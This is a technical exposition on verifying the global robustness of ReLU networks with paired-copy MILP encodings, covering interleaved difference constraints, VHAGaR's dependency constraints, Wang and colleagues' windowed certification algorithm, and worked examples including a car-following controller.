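The exact range of x̂₃ − x₃ is from −0.2 to 0.2. When the first two neurons are both on, y₃ = 1.5p − 0.5q, so changing each input by at most 0.1 changes y₃ by at most 0.2. With only the first on, y₃ = p + 0.5q, and with only the second on, y₃ = 0.5p − q. In either case y₃ changes by at most 0.15, and with both off it does not change. A straight line from one input to the other may cross several of these regions, but y₃ changes along each segment by at most that segment's fraction of 0.2, so the total change is at most 0.2. The last ReLU cannot enlarge it. The pair (0.6, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.5) reaches a difference of 0.2.

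**Basic encoding, by decomposition.** Decomposition splits the network into smaller problems and passes on only the ranges of their outputs. The first two problems show that x₁, x₂, x̂₁ and x̂₂ all lie between 0 and 1.5. The constraint that the inputs are close is lost after one layer, so the third problem allows x₁ = x₂ = 0 in the first copy and x̂₁ = 1.5, x̂₂ = 0 in the second. The computed output difference can be anything from −1.5 to 1.5, which is 7.5 times the true range.

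The relaxed basic encoding keeps the whole network in one program and replaces each ReLU with its triangle relaxation. Wang and colleagues give the range of the output difference as −2.85 to 1.5, which they describe as a 10.9-fold over-approximation, and they repeat the figure in a 2023 extended abstract. The printed range cannot be the relaxed range, which must be symmetric about zero because exchanging the two copies reverses the sign of the difference. The same comparison lists both relaxed outputs as lying between 0 and 1.44, which rules out a difference of −2.85.

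The correct range is ±1.34, the value from the previous section. The difference reaches 1.34 in magnitude when the first copy's input is (0.6, 0.35) and the second copy's is (0.7, 0.35). At the first input, x₁ has its true value of 0.775, and the triangle lets x₂ reach 0.775 as well, although its true value is 0.05. The two cancel, so the first output can be 0. At the second input, the triangles allow x̂₁ = 1.1875 and x̂₂ = 0, so ŷ₃ = 1.1875 and the last triangle allows an output of 1.34. The over-approximation is therefore about 6.7-fold. This corrects the size of interleaving's advantage on this example but not its direction.

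Wang and colleagues also applied both techniques to the local problem around p = q = 0, where the largest output is 0.125. Decomposition gave an upper bound of 0.15 and relaxation gave 0.144. Both are within 20 per cent of the largest output because the ranges of y are narrow there.

**Interleaved encoding, by decomposition.** The verifier now also passes the ranges of Δx₁ and Δx₂, both ±0.15, to the last problem. Therefore Δy₃ = Δx₁ − Δx₂ lies between −0.3 and 0.3, and so does the output difference. One solution reaches 0.3 with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0.5 in the first copy and x̂₁ = 1.15, x̂₂ = 0.35 in the second. No real pair does this, because the two neurons share their inputs and the decomposition drops that constraint. Raising y₁ by 0.15 requires raising both inputs by 0.1, which makes y₂ rise by 0.05 rather than fall by 0.15.

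**Interleaved encoding, by relaxation.** The relaxation keeps the shared inputs. Wang and colleagues use ranges of ±0.15 for Δy₁ and Δy₂ and ±0.3 for Δy₃. The lines at the first two neurons give

Δx₁ ≤ (Δy₁ + 0.15)/2 and Δx₂ ≥ (Δy₂ − 0.15)/2,

so that

Δy₃ = Δx₁ − Δx₂ ≤ (Δy₁ − Δy₂ + 0.3)/2 = (1.5Δp − 0.5Δq + 0.3)/2 ≤ (0.2 + 0.3)/2 = 0.25.

The line at the last neuron then gives Δx₃ ≤ (0.25 + 0.3)/2 = 0.275. The same calculation with the signs reversed gives Δx₃ ≥ −0.275. The maximum occurs when p rises by 0.1 and q falls by 0.1. This change raises y₁ by only 0.05, but the line at the first neuron allows x₁ to rise by 0.1, which explains the increase from 0.2 to 0.25. The last ReLU adds the other 0.025.

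That last error is avoidable, since the calculation shows that Δy₃ is at most 0.25 and the range ±0.3 was wider than necessary. Using ±0.25 for the last neuron gives Δx₃ ≤ (0.25 + 0.25)/2 = 0.25. Each layer's range is worth computing from the relaxed program for the preceding layers, since every later line depends on it.

| Method at δ = 0.1 | Bound on the output difference | Multiple of the true value |
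|---|---|---|
| Exact program | ±0.2 | 1 |
| Basic encoding, decomposition | ±1.5 | 7.5 |
| Basic encoding, relaxation | ±1.34 | 6.7 |
| Interleaved encoding, decomposition | ±0.3 | 1.5 |
| Interleaved encoding, relaxation | ±0.275 | 1.38 |
| The same, with the range of Δy₃ recomputed | ±0.25 | 1.25 |

Every layer needs difference constraints, because a single ReLU without one can undo most of the gain from the layer before. Suppose the interleaved program contains the ranges ±0.15 for Δx₁ and Δx₂ but describes the last neuron only by two separate triangles. Then y₃ = 0 and ŷ₃ = 0.3 are possible, and the first output can be 0 while the second is (0.3 + 1.5)/2 = 0.9.

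The ranges still grow with depth. If a verifier passes on only ranges, each layer can multiply the largest difference by the largest sum of absolute weights going into one neuron. In the small network, that sum is 1.5 in the first layer and 2 in the second, and 0.1 × 1.5 × 2 gives the 0.3 found by decomposition. Ten layers with a sum of 2 each would multiply δ by 1,024. The lines give tighter ranges because they keep the connection to the inputs, but they add an error at every unstable neuron, and later layers amplify it. Paulsen and Wang say they give some hidden differences their own symbols because of this growth.

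### When the two inputs may be far apart

The difference constraints work well when differences are small compared with the values themselves. Let δ = 2, so that the two inputs can be any two points of the domain. The first neuron's y still lies between −1.5 and 1.5, but Δy now ranges from −3 to 3. At Δy = 0 the lines allow

−1.5 ≤ Δx ≤ 1.5.

The two separate triangles are tighter than the lines. When y = ŷ = 0, each copy's output can be anywhere from 0 to 0.75, so Δx lies between −0.75 and 0.75. Over all values of Δy, the lines allow Δx to reach 3, while the triangles allow at most 1.5, which is the true maximum. For this neuron, the two give the same maximum when Δy has the same range as y, ±1.5, which happens at δ = 1, half the width of the domain. For smaller δ the lines give the lower maximum, and for larger δ the triangles do.

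The whole network behaves in the same way. The difference constraints alone, with ranges recomputed at each layer, bound the output difference by 2.5δ. The bound from the basic relaxation is 1.31 at δ = 0, rises to 1.44 at δ = 0.4, and stays there. The two bounds cross at δ = 0.575. At δ = 2, the difference constraints alone give a bound of 5, the basic relaxation gives 1.44, and the true maximum is 1.25.

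This problem can occur even when δ is small, because the differences grow from layer to layer. In a deep layer the range of Δy can be wider than the range of y.

The triangles also help when the lines are tighter overall. At δ = 0.1, when y₁ takes its lowest value of −1.5, the first copy's triangle forces x₁ = 0. If ŷ₁ = −1.35, the lines alone would then let x̂₁ reach 0.15, while the second copy's triangle caps it at 0.075 and the true value is 0. When y₁ = 0 and x₁ = 0, the lines allow Δx₁ = −0.075, which would make x̂₁ negative. Only the second copy's constraint x̂₁ ≥ 0 excludes this.

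A relaxed program should therefore contain both copies' triangles as well as the difference constraints. Its bound is then at least as tight as the better of the two. The published methods differ on this point:

- Wang and colleagues relax the first copy's ReLU with its triangle and describe the second copy's ReLU only through the lines for Δx. This treats the two copies differently, so the lowest and highest differences need not be mirror images, and their algorithm computes both and takes the larger absolute value.
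- Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Tool for Neural Network Global Robustness Certification and Training*, drop both copies and keep only the differences. Their tool, GROCET, passes linear bounds on Δx backwards through the network with matrix operations, which suit a graphics processor. On the small network this recipe gives ±0.25 at δ = 0.1. But its bounds must hold for every possible y, so it cannot use the fact that some neurons are always on or always off. For a neuron that is always on, Δx equals Δy exactly, and GROCET still puts it inside the trapezoid.
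- Fukuda and colleagues keep the constraints for the first copy, the second copy and the differences together in one linear program. They also choose the difference bounds by the status of each neuron in the two copies, following rules from an earlier verifier called RaVeN. If a neuron is always off in the second copy and unstable in the first, for example, then Δx = −x, and the first copy's triangle bounds it directly.

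Keeping everything adds only two variables, two equations that define them and two inequalities for the lines per unstable neuron. For the small network, the number of variables grows from 22 to 28. The interleaved program needs no more binary variables than the basic program, so the worst-case number of joint activation states stays the same. The extra constraints make each linear program somewhat slower to solve, so the solver has to make up the time by discarding subproblems earlier.

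### When the interleaved program is exact

The interleaved program returns the true maximum ε* under three conditions.

First, the program must contain the complete encoding of both copies, with four inequalities and a binary variable for every unstable neuron in each. The difference constraints are then only additions to the basic program. They remove no real solution, because every real pair of runs satisfies them, and adding constraints cannot create new solutions. The maximum is therefore the same as for the basic encoding, but the relaxation is tighter.

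If the lines replace the second copy's ReLUs, the program becomes an over-approximation, even when the first copy's binary variables are whole numbers. For example, if both copies receive p = q = 0.4, then y₁ = ŷ₁ = 0.6 and x₁ = 0.6. The lines for δ = 0.1 allow Δx₁ = 0.075, so the program accepts x̂₁ = 0.675, which the network never computes for this input. The maximum can exceed ε* but never falls below it, so a proof of robustness is still valid, though a reported violation may be false. Wang and colleagues state the difference relation exactly, as max(y + Δy, 0) − max(y, 0), and a solver can represent it exactly with a second binary variable per neuron. Their certification algorithm relaxes the relation for most neurons of a larger network and keeps it exact for a selected few, so the values of ε it returns are upper bounds.

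Second, the ranges that supply l and u must be valid for every pair of inputs in the domain at most δ apart, but they need not be tight. A relaxed program for the preceding layers can supply them, because a relaxation can only widen a range. If a verifier uses a mixed-integer program instead and stops it early, it must use the solver's proven bound. The best solution found so far may be smaller than the true difference, and lines built from it could cut off the worst pair.

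Third, the program has to cover the whole network at once. If a verifier solves a sequence of smaller programs and passes only ranges from one to the next, the result is only an upper bound even when it solves each one exactly, as with the ±0.3 from decomposition.

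## Constraints between the activation states of the two copies

Difference variables limit how far apart the values in the two copies can be, but they leave the binary variables unchanged, so the number of joint activation states stays the same. Many of these states cannot occur if the change to the input has a known direction. For example, if the second image is the first with one pixel blackened, a neuron that gives this pixel a positive weight cannot have a higher pre-activation on the second image, so it cannot be off for the first image and on for the second.

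Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) turn facts like this into constraints in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*. Their verifier, VHAGaR, computes how large a classifier's lead for the winning class must be to guarantee that a given perturbation cannot change the decision. The first copy receives the original image and the second copy receives the perturbed one. VHAGaR adds *dependency constraints*, which are proved equalities or inequalities between x and x̂ and between a and â.

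### Two or three activation pairs instead of four

If a neuron's post-activation is the same in both copies for every permitted pair of images, VHAGaR adds x = x̂ and a = â, where x and x̂ are the post-activations and a and â are the binary activation variables. This leaves only on/on and off/off, so one binary variable is enough for both copies. If x ≥ x̂ for every pair, VHAGaR adds x ≥ x̂ and a ≥ â, which rules out off/on. If x ≤ x̂ for every pair, it adds the reverse inequalities, which rule out on/off.

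With 64 ordered neurons, the maximum number of joint states falls from 4⁶⁴ to 3⁶⁴, a factor of about 100 million. With 64 equal neurons, it falls to 2⁶⁴, the same as for a single copy. Ordering also saves work during the search, because the constraint a ≥ â forces â = 0 once the solver sets a = 0, and a = 1 once it sets â = 1.

The encoding needs constraints on the values as well as the states. When both copies of the small network receive the same input, the relaxation still allows the error of 0.75 at the first neuron with a = â = 0.5, and only the constraint x = x̂ removes it.

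### Ties at zero

The four ReLU inequalities determine a for every pre-activation except y = 0, as *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025) notes for single networks.

Because of the exception, x ≥ x̂ does not strictly imply a ≥ â. If y = −1 and ŷ = 0, both post-activations are 0, and the solver may choose a = 0 and â = 1. The dependency constraint forbids this choice, but this is harmless because the same two runs also have a solution with â = 0 and all other variables unchanged.

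A proof of validity must show that every pair of runs can satisfy all the dependency constraints together, and one rule for ties is enough. In both copies, let a neuron's binary variable be 1 exactly when its pre-activation, and hence its post-activation, is positive. Suppose x ≥ x̂. If â = 1, then x̂ is positive, so x is positive and a = 1. If â = 0, then a ≥ â for either value of a. If x = x̂, the two variables agree. Every pair of runs therefore has a solution that satisfies all the dependency constraints and leaves the outputs unchanged, so the constraints do not change the program's maximum.

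The constraints remove only ties. If x ≥ x̂, a solution with the first copy off and the second on has x = 0 and x̂ = ŷ ≥ 0, so ŷ = 0. If x = x̂, a solution in which the two copies have different activation states has x = x̂ = 0, and the copy marked as on has a pre-activation of exactly 0.

The rule matters because mixing two conventions can delete real runs. Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis*, used constraints between activation states earlier, inside a single network. Their rules say that when one neuron is in a certain state, another must be in a certain state too, and each rule removes a quarter of the joint states. Their printed test accepts two rules for the third neuron of the small network, y₃ = x₁ − x₂:

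- If the first neuron is off, y₃ ≤ 0 and the third is off: a₃ ≤ a₁.
- If the second neuron is off, y₃ ≥ 0 and the third is on: 1 − a₃ ≤ a₂.

When the first two neurons are both off, the constraints require both a₃ = 0 and a₃ = 1. A program with both constraints therefore has no solution for p = q = −1, although the network outputs 0 there. They conflict because y₃ = 0 counts as off in the first rule and as on in the second. If a₃ = 1 only when y₃ > 0, the second rule is false and has to be dropped.

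Stable neurons can cause a similar error. A verifier that treats a neuron with a lower bound of exactly 0 as always on effectively fixes its state at 1. If this happens in the second copy while y can be negative in the first, the constraint a ≥ â becomes a ≥ 1 and excludes real pairs in which both outputs are 0. An encoding can safely omit the state constraint whenever either neuron has no binary variable.

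### Passing an order through the weights

As in the interleaved encoding, a neuron's weighted sums in the two copies differ by

y − ŷ = Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ).

If every term of the sum is at least zero, then y ≥ ŷ. Since max(y, 0) never decreases as y increases, x ≥ x̂ and a ≥ â as well. If every term is at most zero, all the inequalities reverse. If every term is zero, the two neurons have equal values.

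Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen call this *dependency propagation*. It only requires checking signs. A positive weight preserves the order of an input between the two copies, a negative weight reverses it, and an input that is equal in both copies contributes nothing to the difference, whatever its weight.

They illustrate it with an image of 4 × 4 pixels, each between 0 and 1, and a network with six ReLUs. Four of these form a convolutional layer, in which each neuron looks at a 2 × 2 block of pixels. The other two form a fully connected layer. The perturbation blackens the top-left pixel by setting it to 0. The relations then follow layer by layer:

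1. Fifteen pixels are equal in both copies. The top-left pixel has x ≥ x̂, because x̂ = 0 and no pixel value is negative.
2. Three convolutional neurons do not look at the top-left pixel, so they are equal in both copies. The remaining one gives the pixel a weight of 1, so it has x ≥ x̂.
3. The fully connected neurons receive three equal inputs and one ordered input. The weight on the ordered input is 1 for the first neuron, which therefore has x ≥ x̂. It is −1 for the second, which has x ≤ x̂.

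Six neurons in two copies of a network have 4⁶ = 4,096 joint activation states if no constraints link the copies. If three of the neurons must have the same state in both copies, and each of the other three can be active in the first copy only if it is active in the second, 2³ × 3³ = 216 joint states remain, about a nineteenth of the total. The three equalities also reduce the number of binary variables from twelve to nine.

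Some of the 216 states are still impossible. If the ordered convolutional neuron is off in both copies, it outputs 0 in both, so the fully connected neurons receive identical inputs and each has the same activation state in both copies. This leaves 2 × 2 states for them instead of 3 × 3. The convolutional neuron's other two joint states allow at most 9 each, so the total is at most 2³ × (4 + 9 + 9) = 176. The dependency constraints do not express this restriction, but the solver derives it from the weighted sums once it has switched off the convolutional neuron in both copies.

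### What each perturbation supplies

Propagation needs relations at the input to start from, and these depend on the perturbation. VHAGaR supports the following seven:

| Perturbation | Change to the image | Relation at the input |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | A square of pixels becomes black | x ≥ x̂ inside the square, x = x̂ outside |
| Patch | Pixels in a square change by up to a limit, up or down | No order inside the square, x = x̂ outside |
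| Brightness | The same number e is added to every pixel | x ≤ x̂ everywhere if e ≥ 0, x ≥ x̂ if e ≤ 0 |
| Contrast | Every pixel is multiplied by the same number e | x ≤ x̂ everywhere if e ≥ 1, x ≥ x̂ if e ≤ 1 |
| Translation | The image moves by some number of pixels | x at the old position equals x̂ at the new one; x ≥ x̂ = 0 where nothing moves in |
| Rotation | The image turns by an angle | x ≥ x̂ = 0 where nothing turns in, no order elsewhere |
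| L∞ | Every pixel changes by up to δ, up or down | −δ ≤ x̂ − x ≤ δ |

An occlusion or a patch affects few neurons in the early layers, because each convolutional neuron depends on only a small window of the input. A neuron whose window misses the altered square has the same value in both copies. If the square may lie in several places, a pixel is guaranteed to be equal in both copies only if no permitted square covers it. The other pixels still satisfy x ≥ x̂ under an occlusion.

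For brightness and contrast perturbations, whether pixel values rise or fall depends on e. If e may cause either, VHAGaR duplicates the encoding and handles the two directions separately. A brightness perturbation adds e to every pixel, which changes a first-layer neuron's pre-activation by e times the sum of its weights. The sign of this product therefore gives the order of the two copies' pre-activations, even when the weights have mixed signs. This does not work for contrast, because the change in the weighted sum then depends on the image.

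The brightness shortcut can fail when pixels are clipped. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen state that values outside the range from 0 to 1 are clipped, but omit this from their formulas to keep them readable. Suppose a neuron computes y = 2p − q for two pixels p and q, and brightness increases by e = 0.1. The weights sum to 1, so the shortcut gives ŷ ≥ y. But if p = 1 and q = 0.5, clipping keeps p at 1 while q rises to 0.6, and the pre-activation falls from 1.5 to 1.4. The constraint x ≤ x̂ would wrongly exclude this pair of inputs.

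A program can avoid the error in two ways. It can require x + e itself to lie between 0 and 1, but then its result doesn't apply to images with saturated pixels. Or it can model the clipping and use only the order of the individual pixels, which clipping preserves. Ordinary propagation then orders the two copies of every first-layer neuron whose weights all have the same sign.

Translation relates neurons at different positions. If the image moves by one pixel, neuron k in the first copy may match neuron k + 1 in the second. Propagation still works in a convolutional layer because its neurons share their weights and their constant, but the shift must be a multiple of the layer's stride, the number of pixels between neighbouring windows. With a stride of 3, a one-pixel shift does not line up any windows. The match usually ends at the first fully connected layer, where each neuron has its own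 weights for every position.

### When the signs are mixed

Propagation gives no answer when some terms of the sum can be positive and others negative, although there may still be an order. Let p and q be pixels between 0 and 1, and let a perturbation brighten p by up to 0.1. Two neurons compute p + 0.5q and q − 0.5p, and a third computes

y₃ = x₁ + x₂ − 1.

The first neuron rises and the second may fall, so their terms can have opposite signs. But the first neuron is always on and rises by the full change in p, while the second falls by at most half that change, so the third neuron never falls.

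VHAGaR can find such an order by solving two further mixed-integer programs, each containing both copies up to the neuron in question:

- minimise x − x̂, to obtain l;
- maximise x − x̂, to obtain u.

Here l and u bound the difference between post-activations, x − x̂, so they have the opposite sign to the bounds on Δx. If l ≥ 0, then x ≥ x̂ for every pair. If u ≤ 0, then x ≤ x̂ for every pair. If both are 0, then x = x̂. For the third neuron above, l = −0.1 and u = 0, so x₃ ≤ x̂₃ and a₃ ≤ â₃.

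Two extra programs per neuron could take more time than they save, so VHAGaR tries cheaper checks first. After adding the relations that the perturbation supplies, it goes through the neurons layer by layer:

1. It skips a neuron that already has a relation.
2. It compares the neuron's ranges in the two copies. If the lower bound in one copy is above the upper bound in the other, the order is clear.
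3. It tries propagation.
4. It checks whether the ranges allow an order at all. If one range lies strictly inside the other, it treats the neurons as incomparable and goes on to the next one.
5. Otherwise it solves the minimisation, the maximisation or both, depending on which orders the ranges allow.
6. If a layer ends without a single relation, it stops.

The minimisation programs in step 5 can stop early because only the sign of the minimum difference matters. The solver stops when its proven lower bound reaches 0, which establishes the order, or when it finds a real pair with a negative difference, which refutes it.

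The comparison in step 2 is always inconclusive for a pair of unstable neurons, because both ranges contain negative and positive numbers and so overlap. For other pairs, it can still supply a relation that later layers use. The printed algorithm writes this relation as the strict inequality x > x̂, which is correct if the ranges refer to post-activations but wrong if they refer to pre-activations. For example, if y lies between −1 and −0.5 and ŷ between −3 and −2, then y > ŷ, but both post-activations are 0, so requiring x > x̂ would leave the program with no solution. The inequality x ≥ x̂ is safe in both cases.

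Steps 4 and 6 may miss relations. For example, a layer can have an order even if an earlier layer has none, because changes partly cancel. Missing a relation makes the main search longer but does not affect its result. Each relation VHAGaR finds may help prove the next one, because the program in step 5 includes all earlier dependency constraints. This is sound because those constraints exclude no pair of runs.

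VHAGaR computes its relations once, before the main search, so they must hold over the whole domain. Botoeva and colleagues look for relations during the search, when the solver has already fixed some neurons and more relations hold. Their constraints contain extra terms that switch them off outside the current branch. *Guarding the Privacy of Label-Only Access to Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) also relates two different networks in this way, adding "matching dependencies" between a network and a second one whose weights are intervals.

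### An order also improves the difference constraints

Suppose that both inputs of the small network can rise by at most 0.1 and cannot fall. For the first neuron, Δy then lies between 0 and 0.15, so x ≤ x̂ and a ≤ â. The relaxed basic program allowed x to exceed x̂ by up to 0.75, and these order constraints reduce that to 0. They do not reduce the error in the other direction, where the relaxation still allows x̂ to exceed x by up to 0.825.

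The two lines from the interleaved encoding remove that error. With l = 0 they become

0 ≤ Δx ≤ Δy,

which limits the rise to 0.15. An order between the pre-activations therefore makes the difference constraints as tight as they can be without information about y, and costs at most one extra inequality per neuron.

This step requires ŷ ≥ y, which propagation proves. The minimisation and maximisation prove x̂ ≥ x, which is weaker and not enough. For example, if y = −0.1 and ŷ = −0.2, both post-activations are 0, so x̂ ≥ x, but Δx = 0 is greater than Δy = −0.1.

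### Why L∞ perturbations give no order

An L∞ perturbation can raise or lower every pixel, and swapping the two images in a permitted pair gives another permitted pair. If x ≥ x̂ held for every permitted pair at some neuron, swapping the images would also give x̂ ≥ x, so the two values would always be equal. Small permitted changes connect any image to any other, so the neuron's output would be the same for every image in the domain.

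A neuron that switches on and off cannot have such a constant output. VHAGaR's tests can therefore succeed only for stable neurons that loose bounds had failed to classify as stable. If the first layer contains none, the algorithm stops there. The test takes little compute for the other neurons, because a single pair with a difference of the wrong sign refutes each order.

Global robustness as Wang and colleagues define it uses exactly this perturbation. Their bounds on Δy still restrict the activation pairs but do not rule any out.

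### Disagreement only near zero

The following constraint is derived here from the difference bounds of Wang and colleagues and is not part of their method or of VHAGaR. Suppose that |Δy| ≤ d at some neuron for every permitted pair. If the neuron is on in the first copy and off in the second, then y ≥ 0 and ŷ ≤ 0. Since y ≤ ŷ + d, it follows that

0 ≤ y ≤ d and −d ≤ ŷ ≤ 0.

The off/on case is symmetric, so a neuron's state can differ between the two copies only when both pre-activations lie within d of zero.

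For each of the first two neurons of the small network at δ = 0.1, d is 0.15 and y ranges from −1.5 to 1.5, so the copies can disagree in only a tenth of the range. For them to disagree on both neurons at once, p + 0.5q and −0.5p + q must both lie between −0.15 and 0.15. This restricts p and q to within 0.18 of zero, in a region covering 1.8 per cent of the domain.

A linear inequality can state the upper limit on y:

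y ≤ d + (U − d)(1 − a + â), provided that U ≥ d.

It holds for all four activation pairs:

| First copy / second copy | Right-hand side | Value for the first neuron | Why the inequality holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| on / on | U | 1.5 | y never exceeds U |
| on / off | d | 0.15 | ŷ ≤ 0 and y ≤ ŷ + d |
| off / on | 2U − d | 2.85 | 2U − d ≥ U, because U ≥ d |
| off / off | U | 1.5 | y never exceeds U |

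The condition U ≥ d is necessary. With U = 0.05 and d = 0.15, the right-hand side for off/on is −0.05, which would exclude the possible pair y = −0.02 and ŷ = 0.03. When U < d, the inequality is of no use because y cannot exceed d. Swapping the copies gives the corresponding upper bound on ŷ, and similar inequalities give lower bounds on the pre-activations.

These constraints need no tie-breaking rule, because the derivation also holds when y = 0 or ŷ = 0, with either value of the corresponding binary variable. They remove no integer solutions from an interleaved program that already contains |Δy| ≤ d, so their only possible benefit is a tighter relaxation.

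The new inequality helps when y is near the top of its range. Let y = 1.5 and ŷ = 1.35. Without this inequality, the relaxed interleaved program allows x̂ = 1.425, although the true value is 1.35. Since x = 1.5 forces a = 1, the inequality becomes 1.5 ≤ 0.15 + 1.35â, which forces â = 1 and therefore x̂ = 1.35. The gain is small, however, because for this neuron the inequality lowers the limit on x̂ only when y is above about 1.45.

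If the range of Δy is not symmetric, the two kinds of disagreement have different limits. With Δy between l and u, on/off requires y ≤ −l, and off/on requires ŷ ≤ u. When l = 0, on/off can occur only at y = 0, which again gives a ≤ â. Under an L∞ perturbation, an exact solver can produce this case by splitting on the sign of Δy, as Fukuda and colleagues do in their approximate verifier. It may then add a ≤ â in the half with Δy ≥ 0 and a ≥ â in the half with Δy ≤ 0. Each half has three activation pairs for that neuron, compared with four in the whole problem.

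## Sound bounds from partial networks and partial relaxation

An exact interleaved program covers the whole network at once and needs a binary variable for every unstable neuron in each copy. Wang and colleagues' certification algorithm instead solves many small programs, each covering at most W consecutive layers, and keeps binary variables only for the r neurons per layer with the worst relaxations. It returns an upper bound on ε*, so it is sound but incomplete.

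### One neuron at a time

The window of W layers comes from work on single networks. To bound a neuron, *Divide and Slide* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2020) encodes only a fixed number of layers before that neuron and slides this window through the network. Wang and colleagues apply the idea to pairs of runs by bounding the values in one copy together with the differences between the copies.

The algorithm begins with the domain X as the range of the input and ±δ as the range of the input difference. It then goes through the layers in order and does the following for each neuron:

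1. It cuts out the part of the network that feeds the neuron through the last W layers, or through all the layers back to the input if there are fewer than W.
2. It writes the interleaved program for this sub-network. The sub-network's inputs may take any values within the ranges of x and Δx that earlier steps found.
3. It minimises and maximises y and Δy.
4. It adds the neuron's own ReLU, whose relaxation needs the ranges from step 3, and minimises and maximises x and Δx.

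The certified ε is the largest absolute value in the range of Δx at the output layer. The printed algorithm sets the sub-network's depth to the maximum of W and the layer's number. This must be a misprint for the minimum, because the maximum would extend the first layer's sub-network back past the input.

The bound is sound because no step excludes a real pair of runs. The input ranges are valid by definition. If the ranges entering a sub-network are valid, every real pair satisfies that sub-network's program, relaxed or not, so the new ranges are valid too. By induction, the output ranges are also valid.

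The bound is usually not exact, because the algorithm relaxes most ReLUs and passes only ranges from one sub-network to the next.

### Which neurons stay exact

For each neuron, the algorithm can relax the first copy's ReLU to its triangle and the relation between Δy and Δx to the two sloping lines. Wang and colleagues score each relaxation by the largest vertical distance between its upper and lower bounds:

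- −LU/(U − L) for the triangle, where L and U bound y;
- the larger of |l| and |u| for the lines, where l and u bound Δy.

They leave the r neurons with the highest scores unrelaxed but do not specify how the two scores combine into one ranking. The choice matters because y ranges over the whole domain while Δy shrinks with δ. In the small network at δ = 0.1, each of the first two neurons scores 0.75 for the triangle and 0.15 for the lines.

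The same network shows how W and r act on the result:

| Window | Neurons kept exact | Bound on the output difference |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1 | all | ±0.3 |
| W = 2 | none | ±0.25 |
| W = 2 | only the second | ±0.25 |
| W = 2 | only the first | ±0.2 |
| W = 2 | all | ±0.2, the true value |

With W = 1, the result is the ±0.3 from decomposition, and adding binary variables cannot improve it. With W = 2, the two neurons have identical scores, but keeping the first exact removes all the error, while keeping the second exact does not reduce it.

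The error comes from the upper line at the first neuron. The worst change to the input lowers y₂ by 0.15, which is the end of its range, and the lower line already gives the correct Δx there. The score measures the largest error a relaxation could cause anywhere in its range, which can differ from the error that affects the output.

The algorithm is guaranteed to give the exact answer for any network if W is at least the number of layers and r is at least the number of unstable neurons in each layer, because the last program is then the complete interleaved program. These settings would normally be a slow way to get ε*, though, because the algorithm would also solve an exact program for every earlier neuron.

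### What the algorithm costs

The number of solver runs grows linearly with the number of neurons. Steps 3 and 4 each minimise and maximise two quantities, so each neuron needs up to eight runs. A network with 5,824 hidden neurons therefore needs up to about 46,600 runs. Wang and colleagues certified such a network in 3.5 hours, or roughly a quarter of a second per run.

Each run takes little compute because the number of binary variables depends on W and r, not on the size of the network. With W = 3 and r = 30, at most two full layers of ReLUs lie between a sub-network's inputs and the neuron being bounded, which gives 60 exact neurons and about 120 binary variables. The basic twin program for the same network could need 11,648 binary variables in a single search.

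### Small networks, where the exact answer is known

Wang and colleagues first tested the algorithm on networks that predict a car's fuel consumption from the Auto MPG dataset, with δ = 0.001. Each network has two hidden layers and an output layer. They set W = 2 and kept half the neurons exact. Because the window never covered the whole network, even keeping every neuron exact would not have guaranteed ε*. They compared the results with Reluplex and with the basic twin program, which they solved with Gurobi on a four-core machine.

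| Hidden neurons | Reluplex | Exact MILP | Windowed algorithm | Exact ε* | Certified ε | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 s | 0.1 s | 0.3 s | 0.0583 | 0.0657 | 13% |
| 12 | 130 s | 0.2 s | 0.4 s | 0.0527 | 0.0722 | 37% |
| 16 | 8 h | 0.8 s | 1 s | 0.0496 | 0.0653 | 32% |
| 32 | over 24 h | 74 s | 5 s | 0.0481 | 0.0673 | 40% |
| 64 | over 24 h | over 24 h | 50 s | unknown | 0.0731 | unknown |

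The caption of the published table swaps the two exact solvers, so the slow times appear to be the MILP's. As stated above, they are Reluplex's, according to the body of the paper, the column symbols and the 2023 extended abstract by Wang and colleagues.

On networks of up to 16 neurons, the exact MILP was slightly faster than the windowed approximation. Going from 16 to 32 neurons multiplied the MILP's running time by about 90 and the approximation's by five. The approximation's running time rose tenfold at the next increase in size.

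These timings show the limit of the basic encoding, not of exact verification in general. Wang and colleagues did not time an exact program that also contained the difference constraints, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from interleaving and how much came from the window and the relaxation.

### Larger networks, where only a range is known

For MNIST digit classifiers, Wang and colleagues used δ = 2/255, W = 3 and r = 30 in each layer. The results table lists three networks with 1,416, 3,872 and 5,824 hidden neurons, although the body of the paper gives a range of 1,472 to 7,176. Certification took 4.8, 3.3 and 3.5 hours, respectively. Wang and colleagues do not explain why the smallest network took longest.

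No exact value of ε* is available for these networks, so Wang and colleagues compared their bounds with an attack. *Projected gradient descent* changes an image in small steps that increase the output difference, while keeping every pixel within δ of its original value. They ran it from every image in the dataset and took the largest difference. The network produces this difference on an actual pair of inputs, so ε* lies between it and the certified bound.

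The certified bounds were 1.7 to 1.9 times the attack's value for the two smaller networks and 2.9 times for the largest. Part of this gap may be a real output difference that the attack missed, rather than error in the algorithm. The attack starts only from images of digits, while the certificate covers every array of pixels in the domain, including noise, where the network's output may change more.

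For the largest network, Wang and colleagues reported certified bounds of 1.521 and 1.175 on two of the ten outputs and wrote that the others behave similarly. If one of the two reported classes leads the other by more than 2.696, the sum of the bounds, no permitted change can reverse their order.

### The car that follows another car

The bound for the car's camera network is an example of how this kind of upper bound can be used. The car is safe while its distance to the car ahead stays between 0.5 and 1.9 and its own speed stays between 0.1 and 0.7. The car ahead may vary its speed between 0.2 and 0.6.

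The error in the estimated distance has two parts:

- The network misjudges distances even on clean images. Its largest error on the dataset was 0.0730.
- A perturbation of up to 2/255 per pixel can change the network's output. The windowed algorithm certified that this change never exceeds 0.0568.

The total error is therefore at most 0.0730 + 0.0568 = 0.1298. Wang and colleagues then computed a *control invariant set*, a set of distances and speeds that the car cannot leave as long as every disturbance stays within its limits. They found that the car remains safe if the distance error never exceeds 0.14, which is above the 0.1298 bound.

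With 0.0730 already used, the certified bound could have been at most 0.067, only 18 per cent higher than it was. A bound with the 40 per cent excess of the 32-neuron network could not have proved the car safe, even if it was.

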